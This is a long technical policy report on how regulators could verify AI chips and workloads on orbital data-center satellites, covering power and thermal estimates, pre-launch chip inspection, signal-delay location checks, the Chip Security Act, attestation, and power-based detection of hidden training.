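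The same reasoning gives a limit on training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold in AI laws, might last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers, it completes 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips, or about 360 satellites of this size. An operator with only twenty such satellites could not have done it in 100 days, regardless of what it declared, unless its chips were much faster than H100s.

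### Starmind's published figures

SpaceX's AI1 satellite shows how loose the limit can be. In October, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) put the power of its solar panels at more than 250 kilowatts, about 20% more than the International Space Station's. In August, *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) had put it at up to 150 kilowatts, but that figure is probably the peak power of the computers alone, which *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (Space Daily, 2026) gives as 150 kilowatts.

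At 30% efficiency, generating 250 kilowatts takes just over 600 square metres of solar panel. An observer who measured that area and assumed all the power went to H100s would estimate about 165 chips. If AI1 carries one Kyber Galaxy computer, it has 72 GPUs, though each uses more power than an H100. The rest of the electricity presumably powers the engine and lasers, charges the batteries, or is kept in reserve for when the panels age.

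The radiators are a better guide, because they have to shed nearly all the electricity that the chips use, as heat:

heat = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × radiating area × temperature⁴

Emissivity is 1 for a perfect radiator, and the temperature is in kelvins. Space Daily gives AI1 up to 110 square metres of radiator. If both faces radiate perfectly and absorb nothing from the Sun or the Earth, they shed the computers' average of 120 kilowatts at about 40 °C and the peak of 150 at 58 °C. To shed all 250 kilowatts from the panels, the radiator would have to run at 103 °C, too hot to cool ordinary chips. Someone who knew only the satellite's dimensions could work out that its computers use far less power than its panels supply.

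Neither measurement shows how much arithmetic the chips do per watt. At the H100's rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take 400 AI1 satellites with 72 chips each. If each chip instead ran at a third of a Rubin GPU's 4-bit speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 14 satellites would be enough.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Newer chips, less precise arithmetic | Far too low | Nearly 30-fold in the example above |
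| Engines, lasers, pumps and spare capacity | Too high | About twofold for AI1 |
| Efficiency of the solar cells | Either way | About 20% for cheap silicon, 30% or slightly more for the best cells |
| Time in the Earth's shadow | Too high | Over a third of each circuit in an ordinary low orbit |
| Batteries | Too low for short bursts | None over 100 days |
| Dead chips | Too high as the satellite ages | 9% a year, if Forethought is right |

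Earth's shadow matters less in the dawn-dusk orbit that most builders want. At 600 km, a satellite there has continuous sunlight for about nine months of the year. During the other three, it spends up to 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in shadow.

The figures in the first row of the table are much larger than those in the other rows. A regulator can therefore use power to rule out some activities, such as a large training run on a handful of small satellites, and to notice a fleet that is much bigger than its operator declared. But the regulator cannot tell from power whether a particular model crossed a legal threshold without also knowing the type of chip.

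### What telescopes, radars and other satellites can see

AI1 is easy to see. At a distance of 600 km, its 70-metre wingspan would look about half as wide as Jupiter. Air turbulence blurs details smaller than about 3 metres at that range, but an observer could still measure the panels and radiators. Amateur astronomers already photograph the space station from the ground.

Radar also works through cloud and in the dark. It can distinguish two points along its line of sight if the distance between them is greater than the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, which is the range of frequencies in its pulse. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Haystack radar in Massachusetts has a bandwidth of 8 gigahertz, so it can distinguish points about 2 cm apart. Such a radar could show a docking port or a folded panel, but it cannot penetrate a metal housing to show the boards inside.

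Other satellites can get much closer. In 2024 a Japanese spacecraft, ADRAS-J, flew to within about 15 metres of an old rocket stage and photographed it from all sides. The operator of a working satellite would find such an approach alarming, and a satellite that avoids debris automatically might well move away from the inspecting spacecraft.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or limit chips, Ansari (2026) notes that infrared images can expose undeclared data centers on land. But a satellite in steady sunlight gives off nearly the same total heat whether its chips are running or idle, because when the chips draw no current, the sunlight that would have become electricity warms the panels instead. Even with the computers at full load, an AI1's panels would also give off several times as much heat as its radiators.

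The observer therefore needs an image sharp enough to separate the radiators from the panels. At the infrared wavelengths where a warm radiator glows, a telescope with an 8-metre mirror could in principle distinguish details of about a metre from 600 km away. A satellite 50 km away could distinguish details of 2 metres with a 30-centimetre mirror. With either, the observer could use the radiators' temperature to estimate how heavily the computers were being used, and an error of 10 °C would change the estimate of heat by only about 13%.

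Analysts assess data centers on land by counting the cooling units on the roof and looking at the size of the electrical substation. Satellites are in some ways easier to assess. They can't be hidden underground, and they must spread their whole power supply out in the open, whereas a building can get extra electricity through a buried cable or hide its generators indoors. But a one-gigawatt data center on land is a single site, while in orbit it would be more than 8,000 satellites of AI1's average power, any of which might differ inside from the others.

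The method is also much weaker for small or mixed satellites. Starcloud-1 carried an H100 in a 60-kilogram spacecraft that could just as well have held a camera. The Chinese satellites that take pictures and process them on board need power for both jobs, and outsiders can't tell how that power is divided. Power readings alone do little to show what the chips are running. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection on land, but notes that no published study has measured how often it mistakes other computing for AI training.

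### Counting and sealing chips before launch

The best time to count the chips is shortly before the builder closes the computer's housing. An inspector could check the serial numbers on the boards against the operator's list. Labels are easy to swap, so the inspector should also send each chip a random number and have the chip sign it with a secret key that its maker built in. Nvidia's data center GPUs have had such keys since the H100. The inspector would then seal the housing, check the seal at the launch site and watch workers enclose the satellite in the rocket.

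Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, where seals reveal tampering but don't make it impossible. That standard suits satellites particularly well. A seal on a data center in Malaysia has to last for years, within reach of people who may want to break it. A seal on a satellite has to last only a few weeks, because after launch nobody can reach the chips. (A satellite that visiting spacecraft can service would be an exception.)

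Inspectors would only need to open a random sample of satellites. If one in twenty contains something other than what the operator declared, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the fleet has ten thousand satellites or a million. Regulators allow about 145 Starship launches per year. Checking one random satellite from each would give inspectors about the same chance, over a year, of catching an operator that had misdeclared one satellite in fifty.

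The operator must not know in advance which satellites the inspector will choose. Rehman (2026) makes the same point about data centers in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer. One version of that bill, which deals with smuggled chips, provides for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating hardware before a scheduled visit. A satellite builder would find this harder if the inspector picks from finished satellites already awaiting launch, although opening one at that stage costs more and could damage it.

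The United States already has part of the legal power it would need to count chips before launch. Under 51 USC 50907, a company with a launch licence must let the government place an observer where workers join the payload to the rocket. The observer checks compliance with the launch licence, which currently doesn't include a list of chips. If the FAA or Congress added one, the observer could check the payload against it. But a payload usually arrives at that site fully assembled, so the government would also need access to the satellite factory.

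Inspection by foreigners is much harder to arrange. In the late 1990s Congress required Defense Department monitors to attend launches of American satellites abroad to stop know-how from leaking. The agreements that allow American rockets or satellites to fly from New Zealand, Brazil and the United Kingdom likewise restrict local people's access to the hardware. New Zealand's officials can't simply open an American satellite to count the GPUs, even though their country shares the liability for it. Showing a foreign inspector how the computer works might require an export licence.

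A compromise would let foreign inspectors see less. They could receive the signed list of chip identities, watch the weighing and sealing, and choose which satellites an American inspector opens. They would have to trust that inspector to report the contents accurately. That may satisfy an ally, but China would have little reason to accept it.

### The space inspectorate that nobody built

Governments have previously discussed inspecting satellites for weapons. In March 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international space inspectorate at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva that negotiates arms treaties. The inspectorate would have stationed inspectors permanently at launch sites around the world. States would have told the inspectors about each launch in advance, and the inspectors would have examined the payload to check that it was not a weapon. They could also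 have investigated suspected launches from undeclared sites.

Canada's PAXSAT project, which the government commissioned from industry in the mid-1980s, examined whether one satellite could determine another's purpose. The study concluded that this was feasible because a satellite's function largely determines its design. Antennas, telescopes and fuel tanks each have a recognizable shape, size and position. By the same reasoning, an inspection satellite could recognize an orbital data center by its large radiators and solar panels, but it could not identify the model of the chips inside.

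Neither idea led to an agreement. The Reagan administration was developing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence that might have included weapons in orbit, and did not want a treaty that banned them. The Conference can act only by consensus, and its committee on space has not met since 1994. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty banning weapons in space. They revised it in 2014, but left verification for later both times. The United States objected that nobody could verify such a ban.

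Politics aside, an inspector who finds no gun or explosive on a satellite hasn't shown that it is harmless, because any satellite that can change its orbit can ram another one. Inspections at space launch sites would also miss weapons fired from the ground, which can destroy satellites but would never pass through those sites.

Counting AI chips avoids most of this. An H100 has a serial number, and inspectors could identify and count such chips without judging their owners' motives. That would be a much easier job than the one the Soviet plan gave its inspectors. The political problem remains. The United States has the most advanced chips and the largest plans for orbit, so it would be opening its factories to inspection and learning little in return until other countries launch comparable fleets.

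Existing space law doesn't help with inspections. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, equipment and vehicles to visitors from other member states, after reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The treaty has no equivalent for satellites, so a Chinese official could ask to visit an American data center on the Moon but has no right to inspect one in orbit or on a launch pad in Texas.

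### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification means confirming where a chip is without relying on its owner. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. A GPS receiver would be the simplest tool, but a smuggler could feed it false signals, so the usual proposal relies on the speed of light instead.

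A trusted server, say in Singapore, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,500 km and the chip is within 750 km of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 30 milliseconds would put the chip anywhere within 4,500 km, which includes Shenzhen. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower and cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit.

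An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. The main way to cheat is to copy the secret key from the chip to another device closer to the server, so the method's security depends on how well the chip protects its key.

### Locating a chip that moves at 7.6 kilometres a second

A satellite 600 km up travels at about 7.6 km a second, but this hardly affects a single distance measurement. A signal takes 4 milliseconds to reach a satellite directly overhead and return, and the satellite moves about 30 metres in that time. A delay of one millisecond inside the computer matters much more, because it would add 150 km to the apparent distance.

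The satellite's motion makes cheating harder. As the satellite crosses the sky, the signal's round-trip time falls from about 19 milliseconds at the horizon to 4 overhead and rises again within 13 minutes. A satellite in a near-polar orbit also passes over the Arctic and the Antarctic about 48 minutes apart. If stations in both places get replies within 20 milliseconds, the chip has been within 3,000 km of each in less than an hour, which only something in orbit can do.

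A fraudulent operator could launch satellites that contain only radios and keep the GPUs in Shenzhen. When the Antarctic station sent its random number, the satellite would have to relay it to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would take more than 80 milliseconds. The fraud could work only while the satellite was near southern China.

It is harder to show which satellite a chip is on. The US Space Force publishes orbits from which anyone can predict a satellite's position, to within about a kilometre when the data are recent. The UN register doesn't help, because it describes the orbit but not where along it the satellite is. If two satellites are 10 km apart along the line of sight, a signal's round-trip time to each differs by only 67 microseconds, and the time a busy GPU takes to answer could easily vary by more than that. The operator could put a secure clock next to the chips to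 time their replies, but the inspector would then have to trust the clock.

Laser links can also make a chip appear further away than it is. A reply that travels 3,000 km through other satellites before coming down arrives 10 milliseconds late, adding 1,500 km to the chip's apparent distance. The check works properly only if the satellite communicates directly with the station. Starmind's satellites will have radios that can do this, although most of their traffic will go by laser.

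Regulators want to know whether a chip on land has crossed a border. A chip in orbit can't be unloaded in the wrong country, so it is more useful to check whether it was launched at all. A company might sell 5,000 GPUs to a smuggler and report that they are in orbit, but replies from the satellites would show that the report was false.

A chip's failure to respond proves much less than a response does. If 9% of the chips fail each year, six or seven of the 72 on a satellite will stop responding in the first year without any wrongdoing. An inspector who had counted and sealed the chips before launch could safely treat these as failures. Without that inspection, nobody could tell a chip that failed in orbit from one that was never launched.

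### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind for exported chips. The original Senate bill for the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification compulsory for the chips the bill covered. Later versions are looser. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would also accept periodic audits at the customer's approved site, or periodic certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of its chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman notes that the committee's March 2026 version allows a year instead of 180 days and lets the department choose the method.

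In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add this bill and two others on chips to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final House text, released on 8 December, contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It would also oblige the Commerce Department to require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which neither of the earlier remote access bills did. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), but it was not yet law on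 9 December.

The act may have little effect on chips in orbit. In a June 2026 version published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the duty covers chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers "to or within a foreign country". If the final text keeps that wording, it won't cover chips that SpaceX buys in the United States and launches from Texas, because a launch is not an export. It would cover GPUs shipped to a satellite maker in South Korea. But once they were in orbit, nobody could audit them at the approved site, so the Korean company would need signal checks or an arrangement that the Commerce Department has not yet devised.

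Congress could fix this by extending the duty to any covered chip that a company installs in a spacecraft. The added cost would probably be small if Nvidia builds the feature into every chip, since it sells the same models at home and abroad.

### Nvidia's location software

The chip industry disagrees about whether tracking technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing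 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster's account is plausible, because Nvidia had already built something similar. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data center operators monitor their GPUs. Press reports said the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Customers decide whether to install it, so it helps an honest company find missing chips but doesn't stop a smuggler, who would not install it. There is no public sign that Nvidia has tested it on a satellite.

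Location software designed for chips in buildings could give strange results in orbit, because it would measure the delay over the internet and the signal would reach the satellite through whichever ground station was in use. A GPU that had never left its satellite might appear to be in Chile at noon and in Norway five minutes later. On land, that would be a good reason to suspect that somebody had copied the chip's key. To interpret the results correctly, Nvidia would need the satellite's orbit and the route of each signal, and it would have to get the route from the operator.

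## Verifying the workload: what the chips are running

An inspector who has counted, sealed and located every chip on a satellite still doesn't know what programs the chips run. In 2025 and 2026 researchers made progress on ways to find out, using GPUs in laboratories and ground data centers. None of their tests used a GPU in orbit, where some of the methods would work better and others much worse.

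### Five questions, from easy to hard

A verifier might be a regulator, a treaty body or a cautious customer.

| What the verifier wants to know | Best evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips on? | Electricity use or heat | Easy |
| Is approved software loaded? | A signed report from the chip | Possible with recent Nvidia chips |
| Is the job inference and not training? | Fine measurements of electric current | Works in the laboratory |
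| Which model is running? | A signed report, or repeating some of the work elsewhere | Possible if the operator cooperates |
| Who is it for, and why? | Customer records | No measurement can settle it |

An inspector can't tell from a GPU's design whether it is training a model or answering questions, because the same circuits do both, and there is no separate training part to look for or remove. A GPU is a general-purpose machine for multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. To answer a question, it passes the input through the model's layers, which is called the forward pass. To train, it does the same forward pass, then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and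 Tajdari, 2026).

Inspecting the software before launch doesn't help for long either, because customers upload their own programs and the operator can replace the rest by radio. SpaceNews reports that the security company SpiderOak uploaded its OrbitSecure software to a Ball Aerospace payload already in orbit.

### Remote attestation and secure enclaves

Remote attestation, the signed report of which software a chip has loaded, relies on a built-in key and a random number, as chip counts and location checks do. On Nvidia's data center GPUs it works roughly like this:

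1. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.
2. As the computer loads software, it calculates a hash of it, known as the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a new random number.
4. The computer signs the measurement and the random number together and returns them.
5. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement matches an approved version.

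The random number stops the operator from sending an old report made before it changed the software, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains.

Attestation usually comes with a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else. Even someone who controls the operating system should be unable to read or alter a program inside it. If the checks pass, the verifier has evidence that a genuine enclave started with the approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the enclave's design and manufacturer, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Researchers have repeatedly found ways around Intel's older enclaves, and Ansari treats that history as a warning. Attestation is also politically difficult, because a Chinese verifier would have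 to trust keys that Nvidia installed, and an American verifier of the Chinese satellite with a MetaX GPU would have to trust MetaX.

The verifier also needs a trusted reference to compare the measurement with. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce enclave software, points out that somebody has to audit the source code and compile it to produce one. This takes time and more expertise than most users have. A regulator would have to repeat the work whenever the operator updated its software.

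A more basic limit is that the measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does afterwards. PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, can both train and run models, and its hash is the same either way. Attestation is therefore most useful when the approved program is narrow, for example one that can only answer requests with a model whose own hash is part of the measurement. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype close to this. The prototype's attestation covers the virtual machine, the software packages and the commands that start them, and the program that runs the model starts only after the GPU has passed its own checks.

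On large satellites, attestation has to work across many GPUs. Ansari wrote in April that GPU enclaves did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs. Nvidia now advertises this feature for whole racks of its Vera Rubin chips, the generation in Starmind's computer. Even then, attestation covers only the chips that respond, so if an operator reports that five of its 72 GPUs have failed, the verifier learns nothing about those five.

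### Telling training from inference by power

A GPU's current dips briefly at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model's parameters, because the update mostly moves data in and out of memory and requires little arithmetic. Inference doesn't update parameters, so it doesn't produce this dip.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to identify what one Nvidia H200 was running by clamping a probe around its power cables. They took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no examples of. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without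 having been trained on them. It caught the fourth, which hides small updates among ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for a dip in the probe's signal raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Rahman and Tajdari identified workloads without a probe, using nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. It was less accurate on workloads disguised in unfamiliar ways, with 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest.

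These readings are attractive for satellites because they need no extra hardware, but the operator could forge them, since its software passes them on. They suit an operator checking its own customers, who can't alter the operator's data. A regulator checking the operator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a program to recognize the declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize training. Over 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

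The method depends on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. When he included some training in the reference, the monitor missed hidden training and gave no sign of the mistake. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known examples of training. Supervising the recording is easy before a satellite is launched. But in a rougher check, a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, and chips in orbit will also age and change temperature. Updating the reference would mean trusting the operator to run only declared work during the new recording.

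A verifier might prefer one meter for a whole site to one probe per chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the rhythm in a site's power draw, which arises because GPUs training together pause about once a second to exchange results. In simulations, two power readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of the disguised runs. Small training experiments suggested that this disguise would also require 93% to 267% more compute. The results are encouraging, but nobody has confirmed them with measurements from a real data center.

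On a satellite, such a meter would have to be on board, because the cooling system smooths out the rhythm in power use too much for an outsider to see it with an infrared telescope. An AI1's cooling system might weigh 700 kilograms, so a 30% drop in power for a third of a second would change its temperature by only about 0.02 °C.

Network traffic is a weaker clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips within a server exchange a lot of data in both training and inference, so this traffic may not distinguish the two. Traffic between satellites would reveal more, because inference needs very little of it, but a training job that fits on one satellite would also produce almost none.

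### How much work a power meter can miss

Agreements on AI often limit the amount of computing, so a verifier may want to know how much work a chip did as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could fit under an honest-looking electricity bill. Two limits apply, and the lower one decides:

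energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

time limit = (1 − h) × s

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work may use anywhere from r_low to r_high in energy per operation, depending on the numbers involved, and the verifier can't tell the actual value. The hidden work uses r_hidden per operation and runs s times as fast as the declared work. The term b covers uncertainty about how much energy the machine uses when idle.

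On an Nvidia A100, declared work with 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation. Hidden work with 8-bit numbers used as little as 0.51 trillionths and could run twice as fast, and b was about 0.26. The two limits meet when h is 0.42, meaning the operator declares 42% use. In this worst case, the upper bound on hidden operations is 1.16 times the number the machine could do at full capacity in the declared format. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 0.41 times that number.

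The bound shrinks to 0.059 if the verifier can also repeat the declared work under known conditions and restrict how the operator runs the machine. Power readings alone are a poor limit on hidden computing, but adding re-computation makes them quite a good one.

### Signed logs and partial re-computation

So that a verifier can check answers by re-computation, the operator logs each job's input, output, model and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). It immediately gives the verifier a signed hash of each entry, so it can't rewrite the log later. The verifier then picks some entries at random, and the operator gives the underlying data to a facility both sides trust, which reruns the jobs and compares the results.

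As with satellites before launch, a random sample is enough. If one entry in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 entries at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the source of this figure, also addresses jobs that the operator never logs. It proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data center, so that an operator couldn't easily get the results of a secret job out. The verifier would receive only hashes, and the operator could monitor the line to confirm this. The device has been designed but not built, and it relies on guards or cameras to rule out any other connection.

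Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round off numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and a busy GPU changes the order constantly. In one experiment, 1,000 identical requests to the same model produced 80 different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows for small differences. If both sides use the same random seed, more than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) match. When a provider secretly used a cheaper, compressed version of the model, the method detected it almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The check also takes less computation than the original work, because a GPU can process a finished answer several times faster than it can write one.

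Another approach is to remove the differences. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that produces bit-for-bit identical results for a fixed model and set-up, and supports this with machine-checked proofs. A zero-knowledge proof would be better still in principle, because it shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce one for a single token from a fairly small model.

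All these methods test whether the logged work is genuine. They don't show that the chips did nothing else.

### Chips that stop unless somebody renews their licence

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its housing that reports on or limits how the chip is used. Attestation is a mild example. The strongest proposed mechanisms would stop a chip from working unless it had permission.

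Under a time-limited operating licence, the chip would hold the public key of a licensing authority, which lets it check the authority's signature but not forge one. The chip would generate a random number, and the authority would sign a licence containing that number and an allowance of time or computing. The chip would check the signature and count down the allowance. If the allowance ran out before a new licence arrived, the chip would stop or, in one proposal, slow to 1% of its normal speed.

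Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of these checks across the chip, so that disabling one would achieve little. Each check takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add only 0.5% to the 80 billion on an H100. The obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, that would mean 2032 at the earliest.

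*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes licences of this kind, together with caps on the number of operations and "model locking", which restricts the models that hardware can run. It acknowledges that mechanisms requiring hardware changes may not be ready to deploy. With a simple licence, the verifier would also still not know what a chip is running, since a chip with a valid licence could run any workload.

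Licences suit orbit fairly well because a licence is a short message that any ground station could send, and an owner who wanted to bypass the lock couldn't physically reach the chip. But each licence's allowance would have to last longer than a long radio failure, or an honest operator could lose its computers. A few weeks seems a reasonable starting point. The question of who should hold the signing key is more about enforcement than verification.

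| Method | Stage in December 2026 | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a GPU | On sale | The chip maker and the reference software |
| Classification from a chip's own readings | Tested on nine GPU types | The operator, unless the chip protects the readings |
| Classification from an outside probe | Tested on one GPU | The probe and its reference recordings |
| Classification from a site's power | Simulated | The meter |
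| Re-computing a sample of answers | Working software | That the log is complete |
| Hashing all traffic at the boundary | Designed, not built | That no other link exists |
| On-chip operation caps and operating licences | On paper | The chip maker and the licensing authority |
| Training that several governments must approve | On paper | The governments that hold the keys |

### What makes verification harder in orbit

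Nobody can visit the hardware in orbit, so a verifier can't attach a probe to a cable, replace a broken sensor or take a suspicious board to a laboratory. Every sensor and protected chip therefore has to be installed before launch, along with a spare.

If somebody steals a chip's built-in key or breaks the cryptography behind it, a data center on the ground can replace the hardware, but a satellite may have to fly for years with signatures that can no longer be trusted. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting the satellite accept new keys and algorithms by radio. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) proposes issuing and checking digital certificates in orbit, so that satellites could confirm one another's keys without waiting for a ground station. This would make routine key changes easier, but it wouldn't restore trust in a chip whose permanent key had leaked.

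Radiation can flip bits in a computer's memory. Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, use a rate of one flip per 100,000 bits per day at 550 km for an older type of memory chip. At that rate, a megabyte would suffer about 80 flips a day. Data center GPUs use newer memory and correct most single flips automatically, so their rate of harmful errors should be far lower. But even a rare error matters if the verifier requires an exact match. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system of exact re-computation, warns that a difference of a single bit would make honest disagreement look like dishonesty. A tolerant check such as Karvonen's, combined with a signed count of the memory errors the chip has corrected, is therefore a better choice for satellites.

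A verifier with a single ground station can send challenges to the chips only intermittently. Barma and colleagues assume ten minutes of ground contact in each 96-minute orbit, so an operator might load approved software for those ten minutes and something else for the other 86. To expose this, protected hardware can keep a numbered, signed record of every program it loads, so that a missing number reveals a missing entry. Laser relays could make contact almost continuous. The verifier needn't trust the operator's relay for this purpose, because the operator can delay or drop a signed message but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

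The same lasers prevent outsiders from hashing all of a satellite's traffic, because the beams are too narrow for them to tap and a satellite may have several. The hashing device would have to be on the satellite, between the computers and every laser and radio. An inspector would have to confirm before launch that no cable bypassed it.

The rest of the spacecraft may also be less secure than its GPUs. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) finds that flight software tends to trust its components by default and has few ways to withdraw that trust while they are running. Even if the GPUs' attestation is perfect, it doesn't establish that the computer handling their messages is secure.

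### What makes it easier

Physical tampering is the hardest threat for protected chips to withstand on the ground, where an owner has years alone with the hardware. In orbit, even the owner can't reach it. *SpaceTEE* (Michalevsky, 2017) uses this inaccessibility as the basis for secure computing on CubeSats, which are satellites built from small standard units. One suggested use is to keep the master keys of a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for other people's keys, out of everyone's reach.

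SpaceComputer, a start-up based in Singapore, wants to put the idea into practice. According to New Space Economy (2026), the company planned the first orbital test of its system, Space Fabric, for October 2026. The satellite would create its secret keys after launch, so nobody could have copied them at the factory. It would keep them in secure chips from two suppliers, which reduces the dependence on either. One supplier, Tropic Square, says its chip would help tie the satellite's digital identity to the physical payload.

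Co-founder Daniel Bar overstated the case when he told the trade publication Payload, in *Exclusive SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission*, that "there is no part in the process that needs to be trusted". A key made in orbit can be trusted only as far as the chip and software that made it, and people built both on the ground. Someone has to inspect them before launch and confirm that the key used in radio replies belongs to that satellite. The test would still be useful, although storing keys securely is a much smaller task than attesting 72 GPUs.

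Limited power also helps the verifier, because secret training has to take power and time away from paying customers. Limited bandwidth helps only partly. It slows joint training by many satellites, but a single satellite could receive a trillion tokens of text, about 2 terabytes, in 11 minutes over a 25-gigabit-per-second laser link.

### The Glass Box framework

*Glass Box at Orbit*, published in June 2026, describes a filter between a small satellite's AI and its controls. Before the AI can act, the filter checks six rules about spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence in its own prediction. The title suggests verification of AI in orbit, and the paper discusses orbital data centers at length, but the filter does not verify what the chips are running.

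In the worked example, the AI proposes to look for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The task needs 0.52 watts, which would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short. The rule requires 0.5 watts to spare, so the filter postpones the task by six minutes.

Barma and colleagues say their results come from simulation and analysis, not hardware. They show that the checking time depends on the number of rules, not the size of the AI model. This is useful but follows almost directly from how simple the rules are. The framework protects a satellite from its own AI's mistakes, but it doesn't show outsiders what the AI is doing. If the battery was full, a program that looked for warships would pass the checks as easily as one that looked for wildfires. The log of approved actions might help a verifier, but only if protected hardware signed it.

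### A satellite declared to be inference-only

Suppose an operator declares that a satellite with 72 Rubin GPUs runs one published language model for customers and never trains anything. The operator agrees to every verification method that might be ready in the next few years, and to operating licences if they ever exist.

| Method | What it would show | What doubt would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | The chips are busy | Training keeps them busy too |
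| Attestation | The responding chips loaded the approved program and model | Chips that don't respond; flaws in the program |
| Current sensors fitted before launch | Whether the activity looks like the declared inference | Nobody has tested them on 72 linked GPUs or in orbit |
| Re-computing sampled answers | The declared model wrote the logged answers | Work that the operator didn't log |
| Power and re-computation together | A ceiling on unlogged work | Everything below the ceiling |
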